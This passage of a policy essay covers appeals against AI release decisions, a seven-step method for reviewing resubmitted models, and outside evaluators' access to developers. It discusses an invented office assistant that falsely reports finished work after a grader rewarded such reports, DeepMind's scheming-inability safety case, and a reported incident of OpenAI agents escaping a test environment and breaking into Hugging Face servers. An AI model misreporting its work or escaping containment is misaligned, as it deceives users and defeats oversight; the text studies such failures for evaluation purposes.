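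Developers still need protection from arbitrary refusals. A mistaken refusal can prevent a launch and deprive users of a useful product, and a reviewer who never has to justify a decision may become careless or vulnerable to political pressure. Much of that protection adds little risk, because a developer that gets written reasons, the evidence against it and a prompt decision from someone impartial can expose a mistaken refusal without the panel lowering its standard for overturning refusals.

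#### Whether release waits

In all four appeal systems in the earlier table, the applicant goes without approval or a patent until it wins. The same numbers support this rule for AI. If developers could release all 26 rejected systems during the appeal, the public would get the 8 safe ones about a month early, along with the 18 unsafe ones. A developer that lost its appeal couldn't take back an open-weight model it had already released.

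If the reviewer objected only that the public might misuse the model, releasing it to a few vetted customers during the appeal may be a fair compromise.

### Appeals in AI law and proposals

#### Article 44 of the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies issue certificates for some high-risk AI systems. If a certified system stops meeting the requirements, Article 44 lets the notified body suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and an appeal procedure against its decisions must be available.

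The article leaves almost everything else open, including who hears the appeal, how long it takes and whether the developer can add evidence. It covers decisions on certificates that a body has issued, so it might allow a challenge to an approval, but it doesn't specify who may appeal. Different countries could adopt quite different procedures, which would encourage evaluator shopping.

General-purpose models fall outside Article 44. If the Commission fines the developer of such a model, Article 101 lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The risk of a larger fine should discourage weak appeals.

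#### Evaluators' findings under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no appeal against an independent verification organisation's findings. Under section 5, a developer that disagrees can say so in its response, but the organisation that made the finding also judges the response. The Commerce Department could order another assessment, but the developer has no right to one.

This gap matters more because of Section 3, which says organisations can lose their licence for verifying inadequately protected models but lists no penalty for unjustified objections. Organisations will therefore have a reason to object when in doubt. That may be sensible where the risks are catastrophic, and under the July text an adverse finding wouldn't by itself block a release. If a later version let these findings block releases, developers would need a proper appeal.

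#### Emergency orders

Section 8, which is much more detailed, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly defined as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before doing so, the Secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

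| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Developer requests a hearing on a provisional order | 10 days after receiving the order |
| Secretary decides the dispute | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order expires | 45 days at most |
| Final order expires | 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. Every order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. Anthropic, by contrast, says it had to infer what officials objected to in Fable 5.

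Under the section, a developer that thinks the Secretary was wrong asks for a hearing, while one that has repaired its model can apply to have the order lifted. After refusing such an application, the Secretary can quickly dismiss another that doesn't rest largely on new facts. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

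The main weakness is that the Secretary both issues the order and decides the appeal, although a hearing officer may conduct the hearing. A developer would have to wait for a final order before going to court, except to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. Even then, the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. An innocent developer might therefore lose more than a month of sales before anyone outside the department looked at its case. That risk is defensible given the kind of danger the section covers, but a hearing officer from outside the department would reduce it.

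The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 8 as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that bypassed section 8. This might have protected Anthropic from a sudden export-control order, though officials could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason for an order.

#### Anthropic's safeguards against overreach

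Anthropic's framework lists protections that legislators could combine. Under one option, the agency would have to ask a court to penalise a developer or block its models. For imminent catastrophic risks, the agency could impose a temporary measure, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under another option, the agency could act alone, but developers could seek expedited judicial review. The framework doesn't specify how many days a court should have to decide, how far it should defer to the agency, or whether a model stays blocked during the review.

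Court enforcement would protect developers better than section 8 does, because a judge would examine the agency's case before any lasting restriction took effect. But judges have no special knowledge of AI models and would depend on experts from both sides. An agency with few lawyers might also hesitate to sue a company as large as Anthropic, which has an interest in how hard it is to block a model.

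A third option would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could step in only if the developer hadn't completed the required reports, if the independent evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. That would stop officials from blocking a model on a hunch. But if a competent evaluator with full access wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency couldn't block it, even if its own testers had found the danger.

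## Reviewing a resubmission, step by step

A developer that accepts an objection, or loses its appeal, usually resubmits a changed model. The reviewer must then decide whether the change removed the cause of the objection. No regulator or standards body has adopted a procedure for this in AI review. The seven steps below combine drug regulators' practice, engineers' methods for challenging safety cases and the statistics of repeated testing. No evaluator has yet tried all seven together.

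1. Restate the objection as a condition that a test can check.
2. Get a list of every change since the last submission, with the developer's explanation of the cause.
3. Compare the old and new submissions part by part.
4. Rerun the test that the model failed.
5. Run withheld tests of the same cause.
6. Check whether the change has caused new harms.
7. Record the verdict and the reasons.

The first three steps don't require access to the model, so a reviewer can turn away a weak resubmission before spending time on tests.

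In an invented case, a developer wants to release an office assistant that carries out tasks on a user's computer. The reviewer gives it 300 tasks, each with a step it can't complete, such as checking figures against a spreadsheet that doesn't exist. In 36 of them, the assistant reports that it completed the step. The reviewer objects and sends the developer all 300 prompts, but keeps back 300 variants of them, on which the assistant failed 33 times.

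### Turning the objection into a condition

"The assistant misleads users about its work" is a fair objection, but it doesn't specify when the problem would count as solved. A testable version might require 95% confidence that the assistant reports an impossible step as done in less than 5% of withheld tasks. With 300 tasks, that allows at most eight failures, because a model with a true failure rate of 5% would have eight or fewer in less than one review in twenty. The limit would have to be stricter if the developer gets several attempts.

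The reviewer should write the condition down before the resubmission arrives. Otherwise, the reviewer may end up choosing a limit to fit the result, and the developer could reasonably dispute a limit set partway through the review. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

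### Changes and causes

The list of changes should cover training, the system prompt, safeguards, tools and access rules. It should also name any of the reviewer's material that the developer used in training. A reviewer can't tell what has changed without knowing what the system consists of. Barrett and colleagues, for example, couldn't tell whether the DeepMind case was about the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails.

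Suppose the developer explains that its automatic grader had rewarded reports of finished work without checking whether the work was finished, and says it has retrained the assistant on 2,000 examples that reward honest reports. The reviewer can test this explanation. If it is right and the training worked, the assistant should make false reports less often whatever is missing, whether a spreadsheet, a password or a colleague's approval. If the 2,000 examples are close copies of the known prompts, the assistant may improve only on prompts like those.

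Comparing the submissions part by part can also reveal changes the developer didn't list. For example, the original might claim that the assistant "accurately reports what it has done", and the resubmission that it does so "in supported workflows". The new claim is narrower, so before running any tests, the reviewer should ask which workflows it excludes.

### Known failures and withheld ones

The reviewer now runs both sets of prompts on the retrained assistant.

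| Test | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 known prompts | 36 (12%) | 2 (0.7%) | 94% |
| 300 withheld variants | 33 (11%) | 27 (9%) | 18% |

The known failures have almost disappeared and most of the withheld ones remain, which points to a narrow patch. The reviewer should check that chance couldn't have produced this pattern. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ prompts, the standard error of the difference is approximately

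√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Before the retraining, the failure rates on the two sets were only one percentage point apart, well within chance. Afterwards they were 8.3 points apart, with an interval from 5.0 to 11.7. If the retraining had removed a cause that both sets shared, the rates should have fallen together.

The 18% reduction is much less certain. Failures on the withheld variants fell by two percentage points, but the interval runs from a fall of 6.8 points to a rise of 2.8, so the retraining may not have reduced them at all. The reviewer would need about 3,500 variants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 11% to 9%. It doesn't need to test that many, because 27 failures are far above the limit of eight.

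These intervals assume that prompts fail independently. If the reviewer wrote ten templates and made thirty prompts from each, prompts from the same template would tend to fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 within templates, the interval for the gap would widen to 1.7–15 points. The patch would still look narrow, but the evidence would be much weaker. It is therefore better to write many templates with a few prompts each.

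The reviewer should also rerun all 300 known prompts, not only the 36 that failed. Suppose the assistant fails at random, with a 12% chance on every prompt. Even if the developer changed nothing, the assistant would fail only about four of those 36 prompts on a rerun, and the developer could report an 88% improvement.

Finally, the reviewer needs the old version's result on the withheld variants. Without it, 27 failures after retraining could mean that the variants were harder from the start.

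#### A result that supports a fix

Suppose instead that the retrained assistant fails on two known prompts and four withheld variants. The failure rate on the withheld set has fallen by 88%, or 9.7 percentage points (interval 5.9 to 13.4). The failure rates on the two sets differ by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on variants like these is below about 3%, so the assistant meets the condition.

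With twelve withheld failures, the failure rate would have fallen by almost two thirds but would still be above the limit. The drop suggests that the retraining addressed part of the cause, so the reviewer should call this a partial fix and leave the objection open.

Even four failures wouldn't prove the assistant is honest in ordinary use, because it might recognise the style of the test. Adding impossible steps to real office tasks, with the users' permission, would be a useful further check.

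### New harms

An assistant that has learned to admit failure may start reporting failures that didn't happen. The reviewer could check for this by giving it 200 tasks that it can complete. If the old version wrongly reported failure on three of them and the new one does on 24, users will waste time repeating finished work. Some may stop reading the warnings, including the true ones.

A side effect of a fix is a new objection and doesn't show that the old one remains. The reviewer should keep the two objections separate so that the developer doesn't undo a successful fix to deal with its side effect. How thoroughly the reviewer should check for other side effects depends on the change. A new filter on one kind of request needs fewer checks than retraining does.

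### Arguing against the fix

The people who prepare a safety case want it to succeed, and they may read ambiguous evidence in its favour without noticing. *CoDefeater* (2024) illustrates this confirmation bias with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that those responsible for its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

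Outside reviewers are a good defence, according to *Assurance 2.0*, but they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. They can also be biased, since a reviewer who wrote the objection may be too eager to see it answered or too reluctant to drop it.

*Assurance 2.0* recommends a counter-case, which is a structured argument that the main claim is false. For the retrained assistant with only four withheld failures, the reviewer might argue as follows:

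- All the withheld variants involve a missing file.
- The assistant has learned to mention missing files, not to report its work honestly.
- So it will still mislead users when something else stops it, such as a colleague who never replies.

The reviewer can test this by writing tasks that depend on a reply. If the assistant also reports honestly on those tasks, the fix has held up against a serious attempt to show that it doesn't work.

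Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument and looked for counterexamples to its premises. One premise was that people under normal workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

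The CrowdStrike example is persuasive, but the Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. If the premise is false, DeepMind can't repair the argument by rerunning its stealth tests, even if the model fails every one. The reviewers also judged that the existing test results moderately supported the claim that the model was bad at DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth to be dangerous in use.

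Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal related to arguing the other side, that AI reviewers should examine "risk cases" alongside safety cases. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. A determined reviewer can also think of doubts about any system, and so could block a good one indefinitely. To prevent this, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes treating the case as complete once the developer has dealt with each doubt or someone has explicitly accepted it as a remaining risk. The paper also suggests ranking doubts, because safety teams don't have time to pursue them all.

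There is still little evidence that counter-cases improve reviews. Barrett and colleagues conducted a single review with no comparison, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, also co-wrote *Assurance 2.0*. Their work shows that outsiders can use the method to find substantial problems, but not that it works better than other methods. They also reported that two reviewers tried weighing the evidence by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The reviewers found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

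The review was also slow. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months, and completed only one round. Developers can make a fix much faster. Reviewing a resubmission should take less work than a first review if the reviewer checks only the objection, the changes and their side effects. Language models may also help find objections, though a person would still have to decide which ones matter. *CoDefeater* examines how well language models find objections to safety cases, using two case studies.

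To avoid group-think, the reviewers each read the safety case alone and listed their concerns before the team discussed it, which takes little effort. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* warns that without a systematic process, the search for objections depends on each reviewer's expertise and can become superficial. In a resubmission, one reviewer could write the case for the fix and another the case against it, before either sees the other's work.

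### Recording the reasons

A reviewer who drops an objection should explain why as carefully as one who keeps it. Gohar and colleagues call for a written record of the rationale, the assumptions behind it and the severity of the problem, especially when someone dismisses an objection, so that others can check the reasoning.

For the narrow patch, the entry in the submission record might read: "The objection stands. The assistant failed 27 of 300 withheld variants, and the limit is eight. We assume the variants share the cause of the original failures." If the developer later shows that half the variants had a different cause, the next reviewer will know which assumption to revisit.

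Reviewers who accept a resubmission should also state what would end the acceptance. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate its safety case, because the company was working to improve some of the abilities that the case assumed were missing. For the office assistant, the acceptance could lapse if the developer changes the grader again or gives the assistant access to other people's accounts.

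### Where the procedure falls short

#### Access to the model

The comparison in the invented case requires both versions of the model, but an evaluator may no longer have the old one. The developer could run the withheld variants on the old model under supervision, but would then see them. Barrett and colleagues, who had no such comparison to make, worked from DeepMind's published material. The company helped them only with a clarification at the start and comments on a draft near the end. They write that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the safety case for problems they found very early and asked for the missing information.

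If the fix is a safeguard around the model, the reviewer also needs to test the model without that safeguard. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have the access this requires, under strict security.

Tests of a nearly finished model can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If an objection concerns how a company runs its models internally, retesting the public version won't show whether the company has fixed the problem.

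#### Withheld tests run out

Each detailed rejection uses up tests. If the reviewer has prepared ten kinds of variant and shows the developer two with each rejection, none are left after five rejections. New variants have to match the old ones in difficulty, or the reviewer can't compare the results. The reviewer could solve this by also running the new variants on the old model, if it still has that model.

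#### Nobody knows the cause

If a developer can't explain why retraining worked, the reviewer can't be sure which prompts share a cause with the known failures, and variants that seem closely related may not test for that cause at all. The reviewer can vary the known prompts in one respect at a time, such as task type, language or length, and see where the failures persist. If they persist only in long tasks, for instance, the reviewer has learned something about the cause. If no pattern appears, the reviewer should want a wider range of variants, and perhaps a limited release before a full one.

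### When staff can't speak freely

The developer's engineers probably know whether they trained on the reviewer's prompts, which versions they discarded and whether they believe their own explanation of the cause. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes giving outside evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee would have. Interviews are useful only if staff can answer honestly, and events at OpenAI have cast doubt on whether they can.

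#### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had denied any information to METR or to Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

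Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and denied leaking safety concerns to the press.

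OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give the specific reasons or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

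These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have broken an information policy while doing his job of talking to METR. OpenAI hasn't identified the messages or the rule, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, other employees don't know what Korbak did wrong. So an engineer who doubts the company's explanation of a fix may decide it is safer not to tell an evaluator.

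#### The pilot that followed

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. The work with METR continued. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would assess its safety work from inside the company.

OpenAI gives assessors narrower access than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September, although nothing public connects the limits to the dismissals. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations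 seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic seems to have gone further. In October it gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

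Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there. It will also report publicly which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected Transluce's conclusions.

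Reviewers of resubmissions should copy this last term and tell readers of the verdict if a developer won't let them speak to the engineers who made a fix. The review agreement should also state which topics staff may discuss, guarantee that no one will lose their job for answering honestly within those limits, and let reviewers choose some of the people they interview.

Written questions can replace some interviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and learned things that weren't in their public documents. A reviewer of the office assistant could ask the developer to state in writing whether the 2,000 training examples included any of the 300 known prompts or close copies of them. It would be better for the reviewer to search the training data directly, because then no employee would have to risk telling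 the reviewer about any overlap.
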